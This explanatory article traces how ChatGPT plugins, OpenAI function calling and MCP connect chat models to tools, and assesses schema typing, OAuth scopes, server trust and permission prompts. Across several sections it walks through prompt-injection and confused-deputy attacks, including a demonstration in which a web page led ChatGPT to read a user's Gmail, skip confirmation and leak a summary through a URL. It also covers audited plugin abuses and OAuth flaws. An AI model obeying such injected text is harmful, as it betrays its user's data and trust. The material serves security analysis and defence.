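# From ChatGPT plugins to the Model Context Protocol: how chat models were connected to tools, and which safety controls each interface had

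## How a chat model uses a tool, and four places to put a safeguard

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude take in text and produce text. On its own, such a model can draft an email but cannot send it or read anyone's inbox. Since 2023 the companies behind these models have connected them to *tools*. A tool is a function outside the model, such as "search this mailbox" or "send this message", which other software runs at the model's request. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside tools through plugins in March 2023, and several more interfaces followed. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic under which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), its directory listed over 950 such servers by July 2026, and millions of people used them every day.

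Once a model has tools, a bad output can delete a file or forward private mail to a stranger. Four controls recur across the interfaces to prevent this: schema typing, which sets rules for the form of a request; authentication scopes, which limit what a credential allows; server trust, meaning reasons to trust whoever runs the tool; and permission prompts, which ask for the user's approval. They act at different points in the same tool-use loop, which has changed very little since 2023.

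### The tool-call loop

A language model can only emit text, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* pointed out when plugins launched. If the text contains an instruction, another process has to carry it out.

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email with two tools: `read_email`, which returns messages from the mailbox, and `send_email`, which needs a recipient and a body. The second comes from an example in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), where a request to email Anya about coffee next Friday becomes a call to `send_email`. The user asks the assistant to see what Anya wrote about Friday and reply to her.

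1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a definition of each tool.
2. The model emits a tool call: the name `read_email`, with "Anya" as the sender to look for. This is still only text in an agreed format, and nothing has happened to the mailbox.
3. The application picks out the call and runs the matching code, which contacts the mail service and fetches Anya's message.
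4. The application passes the message back to the model as text, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model writes its answer to the user or emits another call. Here it calls `send_email` with Anya's address and a reply, and the application goes back to step 3.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, sets out essentially the same five steps and lets them repeat for as long as the task requires. The definition of `send_email` might look like this:

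```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
      "body": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

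The description is ordinary prose, and the model uses it to judge when the tool is useful. The parameters follow JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing how data is structured. OpenAI inserts the whole definition into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, in a syntax it has trained its models on. Definitions therefore take up part of the limited text a model can handle at once, and developers pay for them as input. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

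Other interfaces describe tools in different formats. ChatGPT's 2023 plugins put their documentation into the conversation, and MCP tools come with a name, a description and an input schema much like the one above. The interfaces differ much more in who writes the definition, whose computer runs step 3 and who holds the credential for the mailbox.

Two features of the loop matter for safety. The model can reach the mailbox only through other software, which can block any tool call. And the user's request, the tool definitions and Anya's email all reach the model as text.

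### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a stranger has also emailed the user, and part of the message tells the assistant to find a bank statement in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address. When the assistant next goes through the inbox, `read_email` returns this message like any other. The application labels it as tool output, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat it as information rather than an instruction. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

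Before the plugin launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes a public demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in May 2023, within weeks of the launch. ChatGPT used one plugin, WebPilot, to fetch a web page on which Rehberger had placed instructions. It followed them and used a second plugin, Zapier, to retrieve the latest message from the user's Gmail account. It then used WebPilot to request another page, with a summary of the email encoded in the address, so whoever ran that second site could read the summary from the request.

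Neither plugin had to be malicious for this to work, and ChatGPT never sent an email. Fetching a page can send data out, because the data can be included in the page's address. OpenAI had restricted its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which retrieve pages, and acknowledged that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, connects such attacks to an older idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*. This is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the email example, the assistant has access to the user's mailbox and the stranger doesn't. When the assistant fetches the bank statement, the mail service checks the assistant's credential and correctly finds it valid, but no step checks whether the request originated with the user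 or the stranger.

The two terms overlap, but prompt injection is a way of steering a model, while the confused deputy is a fault in how a system uses authority. A program without a language model can have that fault too.

### How OAuth hands over access

In step 3 the application needs a credential for the mailbox. A password would give it access to the whole account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password. Most of the interfaces since 2023 support OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password.

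Besides the user, an OAuth exchange involves the *client* (here, the assistant's software), the *authorization server* (the part of the mail provider that signs people in) and the *resource* (the mailbox). Usually, the client's developer first registers it with the provider and receives a client ID and a secret. When the user connects the mailbox, the client sends the user's browser to the provider's authorization URL with a list of the *scopes* it is requesting. A scope is a permission, such as "read mail" or "send mail". The user signs in on the provider's own page, reviews the request and approves it. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client's callback address with a short-lived code. The client sends this code and its secret to the provider's token URL and receives an *access token*. It then attaches the token to each request, and the mail service checks that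 the token is valid and that its scopes cover the requested action.

Anyone who connects a custom version of ChatGPT to an outside service by this method can see these parts. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* describes a form with fields for the client ID and secret, the two URLs and the scope, and the editor supplies the callback address.

The model isn't involved in the exchange and doesn't need to see the token. But most access tokens work for whoever holds them, so it matters where the client or server stores them. The user also approves the scopes when connecting the account, before anyone knows which emails will arrive or how the assistant will interpret them.

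### What each control can and cannot stop

Schema typing restricts the form of the call in step 2. Under the definition above, a call to `send_email` must contain a recipient and a body, both as text, and nothing else. With OpenAI's `strict` setting on, calls reliably follow the schema, so a call with no recipient, or with an invented field for hidden copies, should not get through. Without that setting, adherence is best effort. Typing doesn't check why the model made a call, so it accepts the stranger's address as well as Anya's, since both are valid strings.

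A developer can make a schema stricter by listing the permitted values of a field, so that `to` accepts only the user's colleagues. The developer can also have ordinary code fill in the field instead of the model. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments the developer already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool for which code supplies the order number. Similarly, a `reply` tool could always answer the sender of the open message. That would stop the assistant from forwarding a bank statement to a third party, but it would not help if the attacker wrote the open message, and the assistant could no longer write to anyone new. Typing does even less when the result comes back in step 4, because a schema can require the body of an email to be text, but an injected instruction is also text.

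The mail service enforces scopes. If the token allows only reading, the service rejects every attempt to send, whatever an email has led the model to output. Scopes are therefore probably the firmest of the four controls, but they are coarse. An assistant that answers Anya needs permission to send, and a scope for sending will typically cover any recipient and any text. A scope for reading will typically cover the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Rehberger's demonstration needed only the ability to read mail and the ability to fetch web pages.

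The AI vendor can add its own, narrower limits to the provider's. In managed ChatGPT workspaces, for apps that support the feature, approving a new scope with the provider does not automatically make new actions available to the model, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Tightening the vendor's setting does not change the token, so a user who wants to withdraw the underlying access has to disconnect the account.

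Both of these controls assume that the code behind `send_email` sends an email and does nothing else. The tool's definition is only its author's claim that this is so. A dishonest server could deliver the reply to Anya and keep a copy, even if the call was well formed and the token valid. Server trust means the grounds for believing that this won't happen, such as the publisher's reputation, a review by a store or an inspection of the source code. These grounds vary a lot in quality. A review covers only the version that the reviewer saw, and its purpose may not have been to find dishonest code. Some entries in OpenAI's current directory carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that the check behind the badge is for quality, reliability and usefulness, and that it does not replace an organisation's own security review.

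Even a trustworthy server can carry untrustworthy content, as when a mail server delivers the stranger's message. In June 2023 OpenAI told developers that they could protect their applications by taking information only from trusted tools. That advice isn't enough for email, because a trusted tool can return messages from anyone who knows the user's address. OpenAI's later documentation, *ChatGPT Developer mode*, warns separately of prompt injection, model mistakes on *write actions* (calls that change something, such as sending or deleting) and malicious MCP servers.

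Permission prompts come between steps 2 and 3. The application shows the user the proposed call and waits for approval. Of the four controls, only this one lets the user check the call against what they intended. Someone who asked for a reply to Anya can notice an unfamiliar address in the `to` field, which the schema and the mail service would both accept. In 2023, OpenAI recommended confirmation steps for actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The first MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and recommends that applications show a call's inputs before sending it to the server. In standards documents, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The 2026 draft of the specification keeps the "SHOULD".

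Whether a prompt appears therefore depends on the application, and in ChatGPT it now depends partly on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: always ask, allow reads, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. OpenAI offers the last only for some individual apps or accounts. The document gives sending an email as one example of an action that may need additional review.

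An approval prompt can show the user the call, but not what the server's code does after approval. Prompts for reads also come too early, because the user cannot know before `read_email` runs that one of the messages contains an injection. If an application allows reads without approval and counts fetching a web page as a read, an attack like Rehberger's can run from start to finish without a prompt. When a prompt does appear, it protects only users who check the address before clicking.

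### Timeline of the interfaces

- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT plugins, with twelve outside companies as the first developers.
- **June 13, 2023:** OpenAI adds function calling to its API, the interface through which developers' own programs use its models.
- **November 6, 2023:** OpenAI announces custom GPTs with actions, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) suggests connecting a user's email inbox as one use.
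- **November 25, 2024:** Anthropic releases MCP, at first with support for servers on the user's own machine, in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024).
- **May and September 2025:** Claude gains connections to remote MCP servers on May 1, as announced in Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world*, and ChatGPT follows in September with a developer mode that allows write actions, which The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* covered.
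- **March and July 2026:** OpenAI reuses the name "plugins" for packages of instructions and connected apps, first in its coding agent Codex on March 26, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI launches Codex plugins to streamline developer workflows* (2026), and then in ChatGPT, where a Plugin Directory replaces the App Directory in the July 9 release notes reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026).

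## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024: a reviewed store with plain-language instructions

A ChatGPT plugin was an ordinary web service plus two text files. The manifest described the plugin, and the OpenAPI file listed the requests the service accepted, using a standard format for documenting web services. The developer wrote both files and hosted the service. Users picked plugins from a store, where OpenAI reviewed the entries, and enabled them for a conversation. They could enable up to three at a time, according to *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* (Rickard, 2023).

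Building a plugin took little effort. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*, Willison (2023) described getting a plugin to work the day after OpenAI announced the system on March 23, 2023. Willison had never used OpenAPI, so he had ChatGPT write the first version of the plugin's OpenAPI file.

### The manifest and the OpenAPI file

For a plugin that reads and sends email, the main part of the manifest might have looked like this:

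```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Example Mail",
  "name_for_model": "examplemail",
  "description_for_human": "Read and send your email.",
  "description_for_model": "Finds, reads and sends messages in the user's mailbox. Use it when the user asks about email.",
  "auth": {
    "type": "oauth",
    "client_url": "(page where the user signs in)",
    "authorization_url": "(address that exchanges a code for a token)",
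    "scope": "mail.read mail.send"
  },
  "api": { "type": "openapi", "url": "(address of the OpenAPI file)" }
}
```

The two fields marked "for human" supplied the text that users saw in the store. The model received `name_for_model`, an identifier of at most 50 characters, and `description_for_model`, which could contain up to 8,000 characters of ordinary prose. The `auth` field specified how ChatGPT would gain access to the service, and `api` gave the location of the OpenAPI file.

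Nothing forced a plugin's description for people to match its description for the model. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) gives the example of Tira, a shopping plugin. Its description for people mentioned beauty products, but its description for the model covered any product in Tira's marketplace, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries.

Developers also used `description_for_model` to correct the model's repeated mistakes. Willison's plugin let ChatGPT query a database, but ChatGPT kept trying a command the database did not allow. Willison reworded the prohibition several times in the description, keeping each version, and later suspected that ChatGPT had been using an old copy of the file all along.

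The OpenAPI file was more structured. The travel company KAYAK's file contained an address for flight searches, a one-line summary of what a search did, and typed parameters. One parameter, `origin`, was a string with a note that the service would approximate the starting point if the request left it out.

When a user enabled a plugin, OpenAI placed its description and its endpoints (the addresses at which the service took requests) in a message that the model received but the user could not see. OpenAI has withdrawn the documentation that explained this, but the passage survives in a thread on its developer forum, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* According to Iqbal and colleagues, the model compared the user's request with `description_for_model` to judge whether the plugin was relevant. It then picked an endpoint by its summary and filled in the parameters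 from their types and descriptions. ChatGPT could also attach details that the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The service's reply came back into the same conversation. A developer could therefore put text in front of the model before any call, and again with every reply.

Plugins had four authentication options. With `none`, anyone could call the service. With service-level authentication, ChatGPT attached one shared secret to its requests. Developers could use the secret to reject requests from callers other than OpenAI, as one developer wanted to do in the forum thread *Service level authentication*, but it did not identify the user. With user-level authentication, each user pasted in a key. OpenAI at first kept such plugins out of the store, according to a developer's Japanese notes on the documentation, *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*. Plugins with access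 to private accounts typically used the fourth option, OAuth.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI put technical limits on the plugins it ran itself, and these applied whatever the model produced. Its browser could make only GET requests, so it could not submit forms, and it ran in a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure. The code interpreter ran the model's Python code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet access and a cap on resources. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the interpreter less useful, but considered this the right initial trade-off.

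OpenAI could not isolate third-party plugins in the same way, because their code ran on other companies' servers. It relied instead on a slow rollout, rules and review. It first gave access to a small number of developers and paying subscribers, partly because of findings by its red team, the testers who had tried to misuse the system before launch. Besides the prompt injection and fraudulent email, they had found ways to bypass safety restrictions and to misuse information sent to a plugin. In the launch post, OpenAI promised measures that would restrict risky behavior and show users when a plugin was running, but described them only in general terms.

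Under the rules listed by Iqbal and colleagues, plugins had to use encrypted connections, and any plugin that acted on a user's behalf had to authenticate the user. ChatGPT would contact only the plugin's own domain and pass on only user identifiers that expired within a day. OpenAI also stated that it would remove plugins that changed after approval.

OpenAI required a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, but the plugin's developer had to build it. Protection against a careless or dishonest plugin therefore depended on the plugin's own author, and a dishonest author probably had little reason to build the step well.

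### An audit of the store

Iqbal and colleagues examined the store between June 6 and July 31, 2023. They downloaded the manifests, OpenAPI files and privacy policies of 268 plugins and compared them by hand with a list of possible attacks. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They revised the list as they went.

They mounted no attacks and put no test plugins of their own in the store. Their counts therefore measure what plugins were in a position to do, and a plugin could qualify through a bug or a badly defined interface as easily as through malice. Some of the counts, with an example of each:

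| Parties | Possible aim of an attack | Plugins | Example in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 | ChatSSHPlug collected passwords or private keys for users' servers |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account elsewhere | 27 | Two developers offered identical copies of the plugin Upskillr |
| Plugin and user | Harvest the user's data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the text of conversations |
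| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO changed how ChatGPT answered unrelated requests |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 | Jio received requests from users who had asked for Tira |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's description claimed every travel query |

The cases differ a lot in seriousness. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin "for ANY user's travel-related queries". With two rival travel plugins also installed, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which one the user preferred. This is closer to aggressive marketing than to an attack. ChatSSHPlug is more alarming, since anyone who has the private key to a server can log in to it. The plugin did need some form of access for its advertised purpose, remote administration, but Iqbal and colleagues argue that the platform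 should have supported this without users handing raw credentials to a stranger, for example through OAuth.

AMZPRO is probably the most relevant example for later interfaces, although its effect was trivial. The plugin helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, and its manifest included an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT normally replied in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered an Urdu request in English. One developer's instruction had changed the whole conversation, and neither a scope nor a permission prompt could have prevented this, because ChatGPT never called the plugin.

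The audit also found breaches that a reviewer could have found by reading. OpenAI prohibited charging users, but PlaylistAI sent them to a payment page and said so in its description. OpenAI also prohibited instructions to ChatGPT in a plugin's replies, but the replies of a plugin called AI Agents had a field for such instructions. One description misspelled "this", although OpenAI had a rule on correct grammar. Iqbal and colleagues called the review process "frail" and reported that a single reviewer had been responsible for all published plugins.

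That verdict is based only on plugins that OpenAI approved. Iqbal and colleagues didn't know how many it had rejected, and they decided against submitting a malicious plugin as a test because it might have harmed users. Even a diligent reviewer would have had trouble catching later changes, because developers hosted the code themselves and could change it at any time without changing the manifest. The researchers suggested that the platform host the code, as mobile and web platforms do, so that it could review every update.

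OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were at risk as well. At least one plugin vendor had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

### From a web page to a private mailbox

In May 2023, Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a web page could make ChatGPT read a user's Gmail and send out a summary. According to the account on Embrace The Red, Rehberger had first noticed that text on a page could make ChatGPT start a flight search with Expedia's plugin, although the user had only asked to open the page. Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more authority and chose Zapier's, which could act on a user's email, files and Slack messages. Users granted this access through OAuth when they installed the plugin.

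ChatGPT was the confused deputy here. Neither plugin could detect that the page had prompted the request for the email. ChatGPT had handled every step, but it kept the user's words, the page and the email in one conversation and applied no rule about which of them could trigger a plugin call. Anyone who could place text on the page could have carried out the same attack, even without owning the page.

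ChatGPT sometimes asked users for confirmation before continuing, but the model itself generated the question, and Rehberger's page included an instruction to skip it. A permission prompt is a safeguard only if software outside the model enforces it. OpenAI's rule on confirmation was little help because it concerned requests that might alter data, and this attack only read data.

Zapier, not OpenAI, added the missing check. Its plugin began requiring the user to approve the action while logged in to Zapier. Rehberger stressed the importance of authentication because an injected instruction could also make ChatGPT open an ordinary confirmation link. The fix protected Zapier's users, but developers of other plugins with access to private data had to add their own.

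Rehberger wanted OpenAI to provide a general solution that would, by default, stop plugins from triggering one another and show users which plugin was about to run and what data it would receive. That would have had a drawback because, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, the shared conversation also let plugins work together, for instance when a user wanted both a flight and a hotel. They proposed running each plugin in isolation, with a defined channel for passing data between them.

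### OAuth flaws in installation

Prompt injection was new in 2023, but plugins also had much older kinds of security flaws. In *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*, Carmel (2024) reported flaws in how plugins connected to accounts. Carmel worked at Salt Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for web interfaces.

One flaw was in how ChatGPT installed plugins that used OAuth. It finished the installation as soon as the browser returned from the plugin's site with a code. An attacker could start installing a malicious plugin, stop before that last step and send the return link to someone else. The link led to ChatGPT's real domain, and clicking it installed the plugin on the victim's account without confirmation.

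OAuth defends against this with a random value, called `state`, which the client creates when the process starts. The client rejects any returning browser that doesn't carry it. ChatGPT used a `state` value, but an attacker could guess it. The attacker could also write a plugin description that instructed ChatGPT to forward almost everything the user typed.

PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, had a worse flaw, which affected dozens of plugins. One of them, AskTheCode, answered questions about source code stored on GitHub. It created an account for each user that held their GitHub credentials, and ChatGPT connected to the account with a code from PluginLab. PluginLab's server issued these codes without checking who requested them. A request needed only the user's member ID, which anyone could calculate from the user's email address. An attacker could therefore connect their own ChatGPT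 to a victim's AskTheCode account and read the victim's private repositories without the victim clicking on anything.

Carmel also found several plugins that could be made to send a user's code to an attacker. The sign-in link for Charts by Kesem AI specified a return address, and Kesem's server accepted any address there. Some other plugins checked only the domain of the return address. Plugins shared ChatGPT's domain for these addresses, so an attacker could substitute the path of a malicious plugin and still pass the check.

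Salt Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT on June 25, 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on July 10. It informed PluginLab and Kesem AI in September, and published its findings on March 13, 2024, after all three companies had made fixes. In TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, the researchers said they had seen no evidence of exploitation. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst quoted in the article, considered the return-address flaw real but familiar, a kind of problem to expect with any new technology. That seems right, and it suggests that OpenAI could have anticipated the flaw. According to Carmel, OpenAI's documentation explained how to set up OAuth but did not focus on how to secure it.

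### How well the four controls worked

Plugins had schema typing from the start, but it constrained the less important parts of a request. Willison's plugin had two parameters. The schema allowed only one value for `_shape`, which set the layout of the results, but it allowed any string for `sql`, which contained the database query. This posed little risk because Willison's data was public, but the same schema in front of a private database would have allowed a query for all of its data.

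Developers put rules that did not fit into a schema in the plugin's description, and the model might or might not apply them. The description of Magic, a plugin that could arrange travel, stated that ChatGPT did not need to ask for names or email addresses. Iqbal and colleagues mentioned a name, an email address, a date of birth and health issues in a conversation, then asked for help with a trip. ChatGPT passed all of these details to Magic. This did not strictly break the instruction, because ChatGPT had not asked for the details.

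Developers set a plugin's authentication scopes in the `scope` field of its manifest. Logto, which makes sign-in software, gave the example of a plugin that requests `read` and `write`. Some developers left the scope empty, as in the manifest in the forum thread *Has anyone got ChatGPT plugin to work with OAuth?* and the Kesem AI sign-in link that Carmel reproduced. When the scope is empty, the service decides what access to grant.

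The manifest also covered only ChatGPT's access to the user's account with the plugin. AskTheCode, for example, used a separate grant to access GitHub. That grant determined how much private code the plugin could read, but OpenAI's manifest had no field for it.

The store gave users some reason to trust a plugin's server, mostly because OpenAI was an intermediary between them and the developer. OpenAI could refuse or remove a plugin, and it fixed the installation flaw for every user at once. Its approval was weak evidence that a server could be trusted, because the audit suggests that OpenAI did not check even the manifests very carefully.

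Permission prompts were the weakest of the four. ChatGPT's interface let users inspect a call only after it had happened. In Willison's conversation, a label above the answer showed that ChatGPT had used the plugin, and an arrow next to it opened the request and the reply. This helped users find out why an answer was wrong, but it couldn't stop an email from leaving the mailbox.

### Withdrawal in spring 2024

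On November 6, 2023, OpenAI announced custom GPTs, whose actions replaced plugins as the way to connect ChatGPT to outside services. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*, the company removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen that day and emailed developers shortly before Christmas, suggesting they rebuild their work as GPTs. OpenAI's head of developer relations said at the time that plugins weren't going away yet.

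The forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* announced that users could not install plugins or start new conversations with them from March 19, 2024, and that existing conversations would end on April 9. OpenAI, quoted by KnowTechie, said the reason was that both users and builders had adopted GPTs. OpenAI's notice gave the plugin store's size as a little over 1,000 entries, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an earlier interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them.

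Gizmodo speculated that security concerns had contributed to the decision. OpenAI did not give that as a reason, and low demand alone would explain it. Carmel did consider GPTs a major improvement in security, partly because ChatGPT now warned users whenever it sent data to a third party. OpenAI's 2026 plugins, described in its *Package your plugin*, have the same name but a different design.

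## Function calling, from June 2023: typed arguments, with every other check left to the developer

On June 13, 2023, less than three months after announcing plugins, OpenAI added function calling to its API, which let developers connect its models to tools without ChatGPT or the plugin store. The developer's program runs the tool-call loop and controls whether each call is carried out. OpenAI still offers the interface, and the examples in its current guide use GPT-6 Astra.

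By June 2023, developers had been building agents on GPT-4 for a month or two without special support for tools. That month, OpenAI launched two models, `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, fine-tuned to recognize when a request needed a function and to write the function's arguments as JSON. Willison (2023) described the developer's part on the day of the launch: "Your code executes the function".

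### What the developer's program receives

In 2023, a JSON Schema definition of `send_email` looked much like the one shown earlier, but without the `strict` setting, and developers sent it in a list called `functions`. For OpenAI's example of inviting Anya to coffee next Friday, the model might return this call:

```json
{
  "function_call": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": "{\"to\": \"anya@example.com\", \"body\": \"Coffee next Friday?\"}"
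  }
}
```

The value of `arguments` is a single string. The program has to parse it as JSON, find the function the model named and run it. Before running the function, the program can reject the call, change it or show it to the user. In the current version, developers list their functions under `tools`, and each call has an identifier so that the program can match results to calls when the model makes several at once.

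### Structured Outputs: from training to enforcement

In 2023, the model followed the schema only because it had been trained to. It could still leave out a required field, add one that wasn't in the schema or omit a closing bracket. Willison found that the output was usually fine, but function calling did not guarantee valid JSON, let alone a match with the schema. JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced later in 2023, addressed only whether the JSON was valid, not whether it matched the schema. Many developers repeated a request until the output had the right form.

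On August 6, 2024, OpenAI released Structured Outputs, which a developer turns on for a function by setting `strict` to true. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the technique behind it, *constrained decoding*. A language model writes one token at a time. (A token in this sense is a short piece of text and has nothing to do with an access token.) Normally the model can choose any token in its vocabulary at any point. Constrained decoding adds a filter:

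1. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which texts are valid.
2. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It reduces the probability of all other tokens to effectively zero, and the model continues with one of those that remain.

For `send_email`, the output has to start with an opening brace and the field name `to`. After the address, the next field must be `body`, because the schema requires both fields and fixes their order. The model cannot add a bcc field if the schema rules out extra fields, as strict mode requires. But the grammar allows almost any text between the quotation marks of the address, so it barely restricts which recipient the model picks.

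Open-source tools such as jsonformer already used a similar technique for models with downloadable weights, but developers using OpenAI's models had no access to the step at which the model picks a token.

On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, `gpt-4-0613` scored below 40%. A newer model, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, scored 93% through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding. Most of the improvement came from the better model, but the last seven points matter to developers because a program that fails on 7% of calls needs code to handle the failures. The early models probably did much better than 40% on a schema as simple as that of `send_email`.

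### The guarantee in 2026

With `strict` on, a completed function call will match its schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists the exceptions: the model may refuse a request for safety reasons or reach a length limit before finishing. The schema must use a subset of JSON Schema that includes lists of permitted values, text patterns and a few predefined formats, including one for email addresses.

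If a developer omits the `strict` setting, the result depends on which of OpenAI's two main interfaces they use. The older one, Chat Completions, leaves strict mode off. The newer Responses API, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls, tries to convert the schema to strict form. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response, which a developer could easily overlook.

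OpenAI also offers "custom tools", which have no schema and accept free text, since a function that runs Python code gains little from wrapping the code in JSON. Developers can optionally attach a grammar to restrict that text.

### Valid calls to the wrong address

In OpenAI's coffee example, the user never gives Anya's email address. Unless it appears elsewhere in the conversation, the model has to ask for it, look it up with another tool or make one up. An invented `anya@example.com` satisfies the schema. Strict typing may make invention slightly more likely, because a model that has begun a call can no longer leave the field out. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate values if the input doesn't fit it. A developer can reduce the risk by allowing `null` as a value, which the model can return when the address is missing.

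There are several ways to restrict the field further:

| Rule for `to` | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | A missing recipient | The bare name "Anya", an invented address, a stranger's address |
| String in email format | The bare name "Anya" | Any well-formed address |
| List of the user's contacts | Every address outside the list | The wrong contact |
| Check in the developer's code | Anything the code can test for, such as a recipient who isn't part of the conversation | Cases the developer didn't foresee |

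The developer has to build the list separately for each user, and OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values in a schema. The list can also make an error harder to notice. If Anya isn't among the contacts and the model calls the function anyway, constrained decoding forces it to output the name of someone who is, and that colleague gets the invitation. A server-side check, meaning ordinary code that examines the call after the model has written it, can stop and ask the user instead. It can also use information that wasn't in the model's input, such as who is logged in.

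OpenAI's examples became more careful in this respect. In June 2023 it suggested a function `sql_query(query: string)` for questions about a company's orders, which lets the model write any database query. The example at the launch of Structured Outputs was a `query` function that limited the model to one table, seven columns and six comparison operators. The model fills in these fields, and the developer's code can turn them into a query. The sample user asks for "my orders", but the schema has no field for the customer, so the code has to supply the customer's identity. This is safer because the model can't request someone else's orders.

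Two studies from 2026 measured the gap between producing a validly formatted call and producing a correct one. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four open models turn restaurant orders into JSON. The 300 test orders included allergies, unavailable dishes and requests such as two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado. Each model processed every order twice, once with the schema given only as text in the prompt and once with the schema enforced.

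The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, produced schema-valid output every time in both conditions. It got the order exactly right in 83.0% of cases without enforcement and 81.3% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With enforcement, it never accepted an order that the restaurant should have stopped, so its errors were mostly a nuisance. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, also reached 100% valid output with enforcement, but only 2% of its orders were right, and it accepted 41.7% that it should have rejected or queried, including an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

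All four models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, and Li cautions that the rates are weak evidence about any real restaurant. But the gap between valid and correct calls doesn't depend on those rates. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, where enforcing the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already well formed. Li recommends keeping strict output but checking each order against the menu and the safety rules, and having the system "fail closed", which means blocking any order the check cannot clear.

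### What the developer took over

With plugins, OpenAI reviewed entries in its store, handled the sign-in to outside services and showed users which plugin had run. OpenAI did none of this for function calling. Developers could connect any function, and OpenAI did not see the code behind it or have any contact with the application's users.

A post on the forum LessWrong that month, *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, argued that function calling lacked five safeguards that OpenAI had claimed for plugins: confirmation before actions, review before publication, calls only in response to a user's prompt, restricted browsing and code execution, and a gradual rollout. It also argued that GPT-4 could now take a series of actions with no human involved. The post proposed red-team tests of the updated models, monitoring of the API for misuse, and tools to help developers with sandboxing.

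The list overstated the safeguards that plugins had. Confirmation had depended on each plugin's developer, the store's review was superficial, and the limits on browsing and code applied only to plugins that OpenAI ran itself. The post also expressed alarm that OpenAI would move applications to the new models automatically on June 27. But the upgrade gave existing applications no new powers, because a model can act only through functions that the developer has defined and written code for. In the comments, one reader asked whether function calling did more than streamline what people were already building. The reply was that GPT-4 would become a more competent agent, and that the team behind AutoGPT, an early agent program, was already seeing better accuracy.

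There is a good case for leaving these checks to the developer. In the simplest arrangement, the developer writes both the tool definition and the code that runs, so the model reads no third party's tool description. Whether to trust a server is then mostly not a concern, unless the developer passes calls on to someone else's service. The developer also knows what a call does. OpenAI can't tell whether `send_email` delivers a reminder to the user's own inbox or a contract to a client, and a single rule for both would be too strict for the reminder or too lax for the contract. The access token for the mailbox can also stay on the developer's server, so a breach at OpenAI would not expose it.

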